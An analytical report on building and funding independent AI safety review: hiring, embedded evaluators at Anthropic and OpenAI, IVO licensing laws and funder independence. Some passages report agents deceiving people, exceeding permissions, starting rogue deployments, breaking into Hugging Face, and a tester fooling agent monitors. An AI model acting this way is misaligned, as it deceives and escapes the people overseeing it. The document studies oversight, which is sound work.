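Safety groups can avoid some of the wait for new researchers by hiring people who gained experience elsewhere, because some jobs at evaluators don't require a background in AI safety. In its posting for someone to run evaluations, METR asks for strong software engineering, speed and attention to detail, and lists research taste only as nice to have. A good engineer from an ordinary technology company could do much of this work within weeks of joining, leaving METR's researchers more time to design tests.

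Security and auditing are promising fields to recruit from. Forensic investigators know how to reconstruct an attack from logs, preserve evidence and write a report that may be used in court. METR needed such skills for the Hugging Face investigation. Auditors know how to choose which of a company's records to examine when they can't read them all, which is the problem METR's six researchers face at Anthropic.

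These recruits are expensive. METR's pay range for application security starts $42,000 higher than its range for running evaluations and ends $76,000 higher. They also need to learn how AI models behave, since a model that cheats on a test differs in many ways from a human intruder. Teaming one of them with an experienced AI researcher would probably teach both of them something, but the researcher has to have time.

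Ottenheimer is skeptical of METR's move into forensics because METR investigated the Hugging Face attack on OpenAI's premises, with data OpenAI had assembled. Hiring a forensic specialist would not have changed that, and Ottenheimer is right that skill can't replace evidence. But a specialist might have noticed sooner which records were missing, and METR will need such people if it ever gets the right to demand records.

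Selection rules can work against experienced people from other fields. When MATS scored applicants to its empirical track for summer 2026, research skills made up half of the total score. MATS multiplied that half by 0.6 if the applicant's experience was distant from the projects they wanted to join, so an experienced auditor could lose up to 20 percent of the maximum total. The rule probably helps mentors find people who can start quickly. But a program that wants more security specialists or auditors might do better to reserve some places for them, or run a separate short course on AI for people who already have a profession.

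Secondments, in which an employee works temporarily for another organization, can provide experience that courses don't. MATS's interviewees said that people can't really study how to build safety measures into a commercial model from outside a frontier company, because the measures must work without making the model worse at other things. METR gained some of this experience when one of its researchers worked inside Anthropic in early 2026, testing the software that monitors the company's AI agents. The researcher, acting in place of an AI model, disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort, but monitors that could also read the researcher's notes would have caught the attempt almost immediately.

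It is also hard to learn how government works from books. According to the interviews, many technically strong candidates for policy jobs don't understand how Congress differs from the executive branch or what regulators can do. A few months in a congressional office or an agency would teach them this, and the host would get a technical adviser it couldn't otherwise afford.

Secondments from companies to safety groups would bring in experienced staff quickly. An engineer could spend a year at a non-profit without giving up their job or shares, which removes most of the financial sacrifice. But someone who plans to return to OpenAI shouldn't be reviewing the company. They could instead teach, build shared software or mentor fellows, all of which safety groups need.

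### Training run by AI companies

Anthropic's Fellows program and a similar program at OpenAI pay people from outside the companies to do safety research for several months, with company researchers as mentors. They offer supervision by people who work with frontier models every day and plenty of compute, both of which independent programs struggle to provide. Their fellows also publish some findings that matter to the public. The Indian Express reports that in August 2026 an Anthropic fellow published early evidence that AI models may be getting closer to training other models.

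The same fellowship program may bring in researchers who would otherwise never have entered the field and help companies recruit the best people before non-profits can. Fellowships let employers observe each candidate over a long period, and interviews by MATS suggest that employers trust this evidence most.

Suppose a company trains 50 fellows and hires 30 of them, while 10 join non-company groups and 10 leave the field. If all 50 would otherwise have attended the imaginary program described earlier, 15 of them would have joined non-company groups, five more than actually did. But independent programs turn away most of their applicants, so they would give those 50 places to other people. If the replacements did about as well, the independent programs would still produce as many researchers for non-company groups as before, and the company's 10 would be extra.

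The gain is smaller if the company takes mentors from the independent program. If 10 of its researchers stop mentoring there to supervise the company's own fellows, the independent program loses 20 places and, on average, six future non-company researchers. The net gain outside the companies is then four people instead of 10. If 20 mentors left, non-company groups would end up with two fewer researchers overall.

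Funders and safety groups should worry less about how many applicants AI companies attract and more about where the companies' staff spend their mentoring time. A company could help by lending mentors to MATS and paying for some of the places, which would let fellows learn from the same experts without having to work for it. Some fellows would still join the company, since 21 respondents to the MATS survey said a mentor's reference had helped their careers, and mentors can most easily recommend people to their own employer.

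People who join a company may come back with experience they couldn't have gained elsewhere. Barnes worked at OpenAI before she founded METR, and Engels and Benton arrived with experience from Google DeepMind's and Anthropic's safety teams. They can probably supervise others almost immediately, while a new MATS graduate may need years. Companies can make leaving for a safety group harder by binding former staff to secrecy or by giving staff shares that they lose when they leave. Staying in touch with people who chose a company is still worthwhile for a safety group, because some of them could be its next senior researchers.

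## Independent review bodies

Many of the people safety groups hire will spend their time checking AI companies. This work takes three main forms, which need different evidence and skills.

### Tests, reviews and audits

Testing a model, as METR does to measure time horizons, requires access to the model but very little knowledge of the company that built it.

Anthropic publishes reports on how likely its models are to contribute to a catastrophe, and METR judges whether the evidence in some sections supports Anthropic's conclusions. A reviewer can find a serious gap in a report's argument without running any tests. But the company decides what the report covers, and a reviewer who works only from the report has to take many facts on trust.

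An auditor checks whether a company's staff follow its own rules, whether its safeguards are running, and who can switch them off. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous requests. The company had not noticed the gap earlier and had to revise its assessment of some chemical and biological risks. An auditor might have found the gap by comparing a sample of the classifiers' logs with the company's description of them, but even a careful reader of the previous risk report could hardly have discovered it.

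### How a review proceeds

METR has published five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports since October 2025, and together they show the usual steps.

The reviewer and the company first agree on what to check. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the first such review, examined Anthropic's claim that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. Later reviews have mostly covered one section of a report at a time. For the August 2026 report, METR reviewed the sections on misalignment and on automated R&D, meaning AI that does research and development itself, while SecureBio reviewed the chapter on chemical and biological weapons. This lets specialists work in parallel, but someone still has to check what the sections have in common, such as how well the company protects its model weights.

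The reviewer then asks for evidence. For its March 2026 review of a report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) received a version with five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public one. It also used public documents, its own estimate of the model's time horizon and early results from tests it had not yet released. Anthropic shared a draft of its internal review of the same report and answered more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. An internal review is especially useful to an outsider because it can show where the company's own staff found the argument weak. But reviewers can request only documents they know or suspect exist.

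Talking to employees helps with that problem. In the 2025 pilot, METR (2025) obtained extra evidence both in conversation and in writing. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, as saying that employees "tell you what you're missing". Employees may be less frank with a manager in the room, which is presumably why METR has proposed that developers allow private interviews.

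When writing up the findings, a reviewer can conclude that a company has failed to support a claim without concluding that the claim is false. METR, for example, reviewed the automated R&D section of Anthropic's February 2026 report and found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion. For a reader deciding how far to trust Anthropic's reasoning, this finding is more informative than a second opinion on the level of risk would have been.

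The company can usually comment before publication. In the 2025 pilot, both Anthropic's report and METR's review went through several revisions. Such revisions correct mistakes, but they can also hide the reviewer's original objections. In May 2026, METR (2026) avoided this by publishing two versions of its review. The original covered the report as Anthropic had written it, while the updated version accounted for changes Anthropic planned to make. Both included an appendix explaining how they differed, and METR promised another update if the final changes affected its opinion.

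Independent reviews can take months to publish. Anthropic released its 186-page August report on August 14. METR's review of the misalignment section appeared on October 20, almost ten weeks later, and its review of the automated R&D section on November 5, after 12 weeks. The leading model usually changes at least once in that time, so such reviews come too late to influence most release decisions, though they can improve the company's next report. Anthropic could shorten the wait by giving reviewers its drafts earlier, as it did in the 2025 pilot.

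### METR's review of four companies

In May 2026, METR published its most ambitious review so far, the Frontier Risk Report. It covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and examines whether AI agents working inside these companies might deliberately cause harm. The companies gave METR access to internal models, along with information such as how they used those models.

METR gave each company a private report on its own models. METR explained on X that the company could then decide which of its non-public evidence METR could disclose, but had no editorial control over the public report. Readers therefore have to trust METR where its conclusions rely on undisclosed evidence.

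METR's central finding was that agents at the companies plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a small rogue deployment, in which a set of agents runs on its own without human knowledge or permission. METR did not think the agents could hide a large one from an active investigation, or keep one running if the company made shutting it down a priority. It expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

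METR also found that agents routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions in order to finish hard tasks or appear to have finished them. It knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which agents had done something egregious to gain lasting power. The companies' monitoring systems caught many instances of harmful behavior but varied in quality.

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face two months after METR published this. The incident supports METR's warning, though imperfectly, because the agents began in a test that OpenAI had set up. METR claimed that agents could not hide a large rogue deployment from a company that was actively looking. The weeks of posts that OpenAI's agents apparently left on a German website don't refute that claim, but they do suggest that a company's ability to investigate helps little until something prompts an investigation.

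### Why METR prefers periodic reviews

The usual practice is to assess each model at release. METR considers periodic reviews of a whole company much more promising for assessing misalignment risks, and its reasoning is fairly persuasive.

A model that works against its developer can do so before its public release, because companies use new models internally first. METR argued in January 2025 that testing before release was not an adequate way to manage such risks. Many of the relevant safeguards also protect several models at once. If a company uses one monitoring system for all its agents, a reviewer can examine it once instead of at every release. A reviewer with no release deadline can also keep asking questions, which SecureBio could hardly do in its four days with GPT-6 Astra. METR says that the breadth of the Frontier Risk Report and its own access to the companies let it put an upper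 limit on the risk without caveats that its earlier projects had needed.

Periodic reviews work less well for misuse. If a model can help someone make a biological weapon, the danger to the public rises sharply on the day the developer releases the model, and a review due four months later is no help. METR's argument is about misalignment, so it doesn't rule out separate tests before release.

A periodic review can also go out of date if the company trains a much stronger model soon afterward. One possible solution comes from the 2025 pilot, in which Anthropic's argument covered both current models and future ones within specified limits. A company could agree to a new review whenever a model falls outside such limits. A reviewer would have to help set the limits, since a company that wanted to avoid extra reviews could make them too generous.

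### Evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluators can follow a company's work as it happens instead of waiting for a report, and having them work on its premises can be safer than sending its secrets elsewhere. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published by the research institute GovAI in September 2026, recommends that developers start hosting them now. It recommends that the evaluators examine at least the monitoring, permissions and security controls applied to internal agents, and the alignment of the models. It also recommends that they work continuously, publish detailed reports at least every three months and have a clear way to escalate urgent concerns.

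Anthropic's arrangement with METR, announced on October 15, 2026, comes closest to this. Anthropic has three tiers of access, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Evaluators in the first tier investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the second receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. METR is in the third, which adds access close to an employee's. If METR thinks a redaction is unjustified, it can object publicly without revealing the redacted information.

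SecureBio is in the first tier. It has already published a pilot review of Anthropic's previous risk report, and Anthropic says it will consider expanding SecureBio's access and publication rights after the current review. Starting with a narrow review lets each side learn how the other works. It also lets a company reward an evaluator it likes with better terms.

The METR team works separately from the rest of the organization. Even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the team's material, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. This protects Anthropic's secrets, but it also prevents the team from asking most of its colleagues to check a conclusion.

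Anthropic normally withholds details of model architecture from evaluators, partly because they may also work with its competitors. This could matter because METR relied partly on such details when it found, in the Frontier Risk Report, that monitoring a model's written reasoning was likely to work. The details showed that the models could not do long chains of reasoning without writing them down. Evaluators need to know if a future design changes that. Anthropic says it generally tries to share such information, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it.

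OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. In September 2026, its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table compares the two developers' arrangements, leaving out Anthropic's separate partnership with Accenture.

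| Evaluator and developer | What the evaluator examines | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | Its findings without approval, subject to narrow redactions that it can dispute publicly |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of one risk report | What Anthropic approves |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI would detect it | Two reports, with redactions whose effects it can explain |
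| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Findings after redaction |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Findings after redaction, but none about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Some findings, though it works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

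These projects are useful. METR will be able to set its own priorities within the training run, and OpenAI has tentatively agreed to a second, broader assessment of its monitoring. Transluce's first assessment lasts only six weeks, but Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow it with about eight weeks of work in early 2027, with access to more models and to information on how test results affect release decisions. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that assessors may receive source code, training data and saved versions of unfinished models, material that few outsiders have ever seen.

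Assessors still have less access than employees do. They can't see Slack, where employees discuss their work, and OpenAI limits whom they can talk to. If an employee who isn't on Apollo's approved list contacts the team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo can say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI can in many cases approve the individual members of an assessor's team.

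thezvi points out that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which may be the most important gap in the assessments. They will only test models and review some of OpenAI's claims about them. METR's assessment is also narrower than the broad survey of misalignment it had proposed in October, as OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote.

OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It also said assessors could ask to speak to employees who were not on the approved list. This is a reasonable defense of a pilot, but the pilot falls short of what Altman promised. The follow-up with Transluce will be an early sign of whether OpenAI expands access.

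Apollo's right to discuss its limits publicly is perhaps the most valuable part of OpenAI's terms. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) calls this "meta-transparency". If Apollo could publish only favorable findings and omit the questions OpenAI blocked, its report would make OpenAI look safer than the evidence justified. Apollo earlier worked with OpenAI to test training methods meant to stop models from scheming. That experience should help it find problems, but it may also have to judge methods it helped improve.

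### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety employees

Evaluators depend on employees willing to talk to them. CNBC reported in October 2026 that OpenAI had fired three employees. A company spokesperson said they had violated its policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information".

Two of the three, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe that OpenAI dismissed them because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. Korbak had been the company's technical contact for two of the outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack. Balesni said that in the week he left, he watched outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access and asked colleagues why they had to after Altman's promise. OpenAI disputes the two men's account of the dismissals and says it remains committed to embedding outside assessors.

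Both accounts could be partly true, since an employee may break a confidentiality rule by giving an evaluator useful information. Outsiders can't tell from these statements what the employees shared, or whether OpenAI would have treated a similar breach the same way in another context.

The dismissals may discourage other employees from speaking up, even if OpenAI had good grounds for them. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. An evaluator who never hears about a problem may not know which records to request.

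Companies could reduce this risk by telling staff in writing what they may share with evaluators and through which channel. Employees who followed these rules would be safe, and companies could still punish anyone who leaked secrets to a competitor. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risks. This guidance is clearer than a list of approved contacts, but an employee might still wonder what happens after an embarrassing disclosure.

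### Laws that create demand for reviewers

Nearly all of this work is voluntary. When NPR reported on evaluators around early October 2026, no law required developers to submit to outside evaluations. The EU's AI Act recommends that large developers use outside evaluators but doesn't require it.

California has gone furthest among the American states. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills involving independent verification organizations (IVOs), private bodies that a government licenses to check AI companies against safety criteria. SB 813 sets up the framework for IVOs, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors. Anthropic had supported both bills since August, and OpenAI endorsed them on the day Newsom signed them. The framework seems to be optional for developers, since NPR found no mandate at about the same time.

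An optional scheme needs to give developers a reason to join. A 2025 version of SB 813 would have given developers of certified models a defense in some injury lawsuits. This could have created plenty of demand for reviewers, but perhaps for lenient ones, because developers would mainly want the certificate. The Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, warns in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* that badly designed rules could protect AI companies more than they protect people.

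Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act in Congress in July 2026. IVOs are a central part of the bill. Fathom, the non-profit that proposed the IVO model in 2025, helped draft the bill, according to Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom. OpenAI supports the IVO provision and says it would prefer a federal requirement to state ones. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before the current session ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

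Lawmakers in Connecticut and Virginia have also taken steps toward IVOs, and Massachusetts is considering independent safety evaluations more broadly. If several states license their own IVOs, a developer could face repeated reviews of the same models, each taking time from the few people qualified to do them. States could avoid this by accepting one another's licenses.

In Europe, the code of practice for general-purpose AI creates more definite demand for outside evaluation than the AI Act alone. But companies that sign its safety chapter can go without an outside evaluation if they have searched for a qualified evaluator and failed to appoint one. This exception is sensible while qualified evaluators are scarce, but it also gives a company that wants to avoid scrutiny a reason to search half-heartedly.

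Lawsuits can also create demand for expert review. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general said that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". A court can order a company to hand over records that it would not voluntarily show an evaluator, and both sides would need experts to interpret the records.

### How an IVO would gain and lose its license

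Under Fathom's model, the government decides which safety criteria matter and licenses private bodies (IVOs) to check whether companies meet them. The government therefore needs enough experts to tell a good IVO from a bad one, but not enough to examine every model itself.

Under the 2025 version of SB 813, a group could apply to the state attorney general for a license as a "multistakeholder regulatory organization", which the bill's backers now call an IVO. The group would submit a plan for judging whether models kept risk at an acceptable level. Before granting a license, the attorney general would consider the quality of the plan and the group's independence from the AI industry. The licensed group could then certify developers that met its requirements and withdraw the certificate if they stopped meeting them.

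The attorney general could revoke the license for any of five reasons:

- the group's plan was materially misleading or inaccurate;
- the group systematically failed to follow its plan;
- a change had compromised its independence from the industry;
- new technology had made its methods obsolete;
- a model that it had certified caused significant harm.

Lawmakers rewrote parts of the bill before Newsom signed it, so these grounds show an example of the design but may not match current law.

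Revoking the licenses of independent verification organizations (IVOs) that use obsolete methods is especially important because an AI safety test can become useless within a year. METR would probably have replaced its saturated set of tasks sooner if it had needed to do so to keep a license. The regulator would need a way to detect obsolete methods, such as giving every IVO the same model with known flaws and checking which IVOs find the flaws.

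The last ground is harder to apply fairly, because a careful reviewer can certify a model that later causes harm, and a careless one may go years without an incident. If regulators revoked licenses after every serious incident, competent groups might refuse to review the most dangerous models. It would make more sense for regulators to investigate each incident and revoke the license only if the IVO had missed something a competent reviewer would have found.

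Freedman argues for licensing mainly because evaluators who depend on AI companies for revenue have an incentive to start "rubber-stamping stuff". A license that the government can revoke gives them a reason to be strict, but only if the government is willing to revoke it. When only a few IVOs exist, revoking one license could leave several developers without a reviewer, so a regulator may tolerate work it knows is poor.

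### Shared standards

Without common standards, a company can use the same name for a two-week test and a year of close inspection. Two organizations are trying to fix this in different ways.

The AI Evaluator Forum brings evaluators together, and its standard, AEF-1, sets minimum conditions for an independent evaluation. The reference list of *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) names the forum's chair, Conrad Stosz, as the standard's first author and dates the current version to December 2025. AEF-1 can't force a company to offer better terms, but evaluators can cite it in negotiations. It also lets readers see where a particular evaluation fell short, as SecureBio's disclosure about GPT-6 Astra did.

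AEF-1 also requires evaluators to publish a policy for disclosing any vulnerabilities they find. Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* separates security vulnerabilities, which attackers could exploit and developers could fix, from behavioral flaws such as unreliable answers. Transluce tells the developer about a security vulnerability before it tells the public, which gives the developer time to fix it. Separating the two categories makes it harder for a company to delay criticism of a model's behavior by calling it a security matter.

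AVERI, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, focuses on auditing whole companies. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by AVERI researchers and others, proposes four levels of assurance. The lowest is a time-limited audit of particular systems, and the highest is continuous verification designed to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. These levels would help regulators match the depth of an audit to the risk. They would also help the public judge how much a favorable result means, since an auditor can rule out much less at the lowest level than at the highest.

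AEF-1 helps readers judge whether an evaluator had decent working conditions, while assurance levels describe how much the auditor could verify. Neither measures whether reviewers are competent. A group could have 20 business days, full access and a sound disclosure policy and still ask the wrong questions. Testing reviewers on cases with known flaws would measure competence more directly, though someone would have to keep inventing new cases.

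### How many reviewers it would take

The number of reviewers depends on how often they review each developer and how much work a review takes:

*reviewers = developers × reviews per year × staff-weeks per review ÷ working weeks per year*

If eight developers each needed two reviews a year and each review took 40 staff-weeks, the reviews would require 640 staff-weeks a year, or about 14 full-time reviewers working 46 weeks each. If each developer instead had five embedded evaluators, the field would need 40 people. METR has fewer than 50 staff, so periodic reviews would occupy more than a quarter of the staff of an organization its size, and embedded evaluation would occupy more than four-fifths.

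The first figure could easily be too low. Apollo's six people will spend four months on four claims at OpenAI, which comes to about 100 staff-weeks if they all work full-time. At that rate, reviewing eight developers twice a year would take about 35 reviewers, almost as many as the 40 needed to embed five at each. The depth of the work may therefore affect staffing more than the choice between periodic and embedded review.

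The number of reviewers needed also depends on timing. If a law required all eight developers to complete a review in the same 12 weeks, the field would need 27 reviewers, even if each review took only 40 staff-weeks. Half of them would have nothing to review for much of the year. Regulators can avoid this at no cost by giving developers different deadlines.

AI agents could reduce human work, but perhaps not by much yet. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack had to delegate much of their reading to agents. According to Mother Jones, one investigator, Ryan Greenblatt, later said the results were often wrong, overconfident or missing important details. A reviewer who has to check every important claim by hand still spends a lot of time on each one.

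### Whether mandates would outrun the supply

A law can require reviews before enough people have been trained to do them. Freedman estimates that the field has a few dozen organizations worldwide, and not all of them can examine a frontier developer. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the right expertise will probably have already encountered those they assess. If a mandate takes effect while qualified reviewers are scarce, companies will hire whoever is available. The public would then get reports that look reassuring but rest on too little work. Jacob Krell, who calls such reports "sampling error dressed up as assurance", doubted that six people could audit Anthropic.

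Supporters of mandates reply that there won't be enough reviewers until there is demand for them. People are reluctant to specialize in a job that depends on the goodwill of a few companies, and donors can't easily judge how many reviewers to pay for. Freedman already expects an "influx of capital" into the field. The recent growth of METR and Vals AI suggests that expected demand can attract money even before a law requires reviews. But neither money nor a mandate can produce experienced reviewers within a few months.

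Both sides could be right on different timescales, so the date a requirement takes effect matters a great deal. If a field with 14 reviewers grew by 40 percent a year, roughly METR's recent rate, it would take a little over three years to reach 40. A law could require one review a year at the largest developers at first and embedded evaluators three years later, with the schedule set from the start. Reviewers and their employers would know the work was coming, and the first reviews would help train people for the later ones.

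During those years, regulators would need a better response to reviewer shortages than letting companies skip the review. They could require a developer that couldn't find a qualified reviewer to publish an account of its search, give the regulator the records a reviewer would have seen, and undergo the review once someone became available. The developer would then gain little by delaying, and the regulator would learn where the shortages were.

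## Paying reviewers while keeping them independent

Embedding five reviewers at each of eight AI developers would take 40 people. METR advertises up to $503,000 a year for someone who runs evaluations. If security, support staff and AI use double that figure, the 40 reviewers would cost about $40 million a year. Anthropic spent more than that on compute and infrastructure every day in the second quarter of 2026, so the companies can easily afford to pay the reviewers. But whoever pays a reviewer may also influence what the reviewer reports.

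The table compares four ways to pay.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who chooses the reviewer | Who can end the work | How much it can raise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company fees | The developer under review | The developer | The developer | Hundreds of millions of dollars a year, if developers are willing |
| Philanthropy | Donors | The reviewer and the developer, by agreement | Donors, by not renewing a grant | Tens of millions of dollars a year so far |
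| Pooled industry funding | Several developers | The fund's administrator | The administrator | About $100 million a year from a small levy |
| Government funding | Taxpayers | A public agency | The agency or the legislature | About £100 million a year for Britain's whole institute from 2027; uncertain in the United States |

A developer that grants access voluntarily can end a review under any of these arrangements by withdrawing that access. Changing who pays a reviewer removes one kind of pressure, but only a legal right of access removes the threat of losing access.

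### Company fees

Anthropic announced Accenture as its first embedded evaluator on September 18, 2026, and is paying for the work. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for such evaluations. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will test models and their safeguards and assess whether the models behave as intended.

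Anthropic said that in the long term "funding should come from pooled or government sources" instead of direct payments, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation* traces this position to a policy framework that Anthropic published in June. Until such sources exist, Anthropic plans to use different funding arrangements for different evaluators, Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic, ACN To Invest $1B Each In Frontier AI Evaluation* reports.

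Direct payment is fast. Anthropic announced its partnership with Accenture six days after its chief executive promised to host embedded evaluators, and it didn't have to persuade a donor or a legislature first. The partnership's expected $1 billion comes to $200 million a year, five times the estimated cost of 40 reviewers. But Anthropic chose Accenture and can presumably decline to renew the arrangement, so Accenture has a reason to avoid upsetting Anthropic.

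Accenture's other business with Anthropic may be a bigger problem than the fees. In December 2025 the two companies formed a joint business group to help other firms adopt Claude, and planned to train about 30,000 Accenture employees to use it (Anthropic, 2025). No customer has a larger deployment of Claude Code than Accenture, according to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026). If Faculty found a serious danger in Claude, Accenture's consultants would have to explain it to clients who had adopted Claude on their advice.

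OpenAI would face the same conflict if it hired Accenture instead. A week before its deal with Anthropic, Accenture agreed to train hundreds of thousands of its workers on an OpenAI product, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Accenture, Anthropic strike multi-year partnership to boost AI adoption* (2025).

Financial auditors have been in a similar position. Koivula and Tlaie (2025) recall in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts, and ignored signs of fraud. After Enron collapsed, the US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which bars auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the listed companies they audit. AI evaluators face no equivalent rule.

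More than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, proposed something close to one on the day Anthropic announced the partnership. Their open letter called for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". The Straits Times reports that the signatories want evaluators to meet at least three conditions:

- frontier AI companies don't own or govern them;
- they have no other significant commercial business with those companies;
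- they accept no payment or reward that depends on their findings.

Accenture appears to fail the second condition. But the letter doesn't rule out direct payment, so a developer could choose a reviewer, pay it a fixed fee and drop it after a critical report without clearly breaking any of these conditions. Refusing to renew a contract arguably makes payment depend on findings, but an outsider would have trouble proving that the critical report was the reason.

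Accenture does have some protection against pressure. It is large enough to survive losing Anthropic's fees, and the agreement lets it work for other developers. Its reputation with thousands of other clients would also suffer if it missed something serious. A small evaluator with a single customer would be much more vulnerable. Still, the arrangement fits poorly with the criteria Anthropic published in October. According to Clubic, these include having no financial or operational dependence on Anthropic.

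Startups face an additional temptation because a developer may want to buy them. thezvi relays a report by The Information that OpenAI considered acquiring Goodfire, one of its four outside assessors, for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly turned OpenAI down, but the owners of another startup might be reluctant to publish a harsh report about a potential buyer.

Until there is a better system, developers could make direct payment safer by agreeing on the fee and the length of the contract in advance, giving up the right to cancel because of a finding, and publishing the terms. Accenture could also make sure that nobody who sells Claude supervises the evaluators or decides their bonuses.

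### METR's refusal of company money

METR, by contrast, accepts no payment for risk assessments. It also refuses donations "made by or at the direction of frontier AI company employees", according to METR's *Why donate?*. Its donors include Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation, the Sijbrandij Foundation and the Pew Charitable Trusts, as Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR* (2026) reports. Other support comes from organizations linked to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has spent heavily on research into AI risks.

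METR uses the free model access and tokens it gets from the companies for research and engineering as well as evaluations, according to its *Featured Research*. The tokens are a subsidy, because METR would otherwise have to pay for at least some of this work.

METR could probably manage without the subsidy. The earlier estimate for running seven evaluations a year was $2.1 million, a small fraction of the $71 million that donors committed to METR in six months of 2026. Its other research would add to that cost, but METR could at least pay for the tokens it uses in reviews. However, it depends on the companies mainly for access, and would still need that access if it refused their money.

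David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, has questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR replies that it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives, but this leaves open whether other Anthropic shareholders fund it.

The most widely read version of this criticism came from Kevin Bass, a Substack writer, in September 2026. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted* reports Bass's allegations that Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz's Anthropic shares help fund Coefficient Giving and the foundation Good Ventures, and that both organizations support METR. Protos did not verify the claims. It cites a Forbes estimate that Moskovitz had donated up to 0.8 percent of Anthropic to a non-profit. That stake would have been worth up to about $7.7 billion at the company's May 2026 valuation of $965 billion.

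Moskovitz said that his foundation holds all of the shares and that he gets no personal benefit from them. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, wrote that the shares did not literally go to his organization. Even if both replies are accurate, a conflict of interest is still possible, because a foundation with a large stake in Anthropic can give away less if the shares fall. But that possibility is not evidence that a donor has influenced a review. METR has publicly criticized Anthropic's reasoning, and its November report on the company's accelerating progress came out shortly before Anthropic's flotation, when bad publicity could have been expensive.

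METR could tighten its ban on donations from employees of frontier companies, which doesn't mention former employees or outside investors. Anthropic's IPO will probably make many more of these people rich enough to be major donors. METR could ask large donors to disclose their holdings in the companies it reviews and publish the answers, which would take little effort.

Personal ties are harder to regulate. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to AI company employees. METR has also worked from a research center that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit. METR could adopt a similar rule by excluding from each review anyone who has recently lived with or dated someone at the company being reviewed. The field is so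 small that excluding everyone with friends there would leave few qualified reviewers.

Gyges also objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. This is true, and a different donor wouldn't change it. Ending the arrangement would hurt Anthropic somewhat, because people would ask what METR had found. But Anthropic could reduce METR's access gradually, and the public might never notice.

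### An experiment with pollution auditors

Some good evidence on how payment affects reviewers comes from Gujarat, a state in western India that requires certain factories to have private auditors measure their pollution and report the results to the state regulator. Traditionally, each factory chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with 473 factories that changed this for about half of them, chosen at random.

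Each of the selected factories got a randomly assigned auditor, who received a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent technical staff then repeated the measurements at a random sample of these factories. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate. The other factories kept the old system for comparison.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of factories exceeded the limit for particulates in the air, while repeat measurements put the true share at 59 percent. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80 percent less likely to report that a factory met the standard when it didn't. The factories also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical variation between factories. The worst polluters made most of the reductions.

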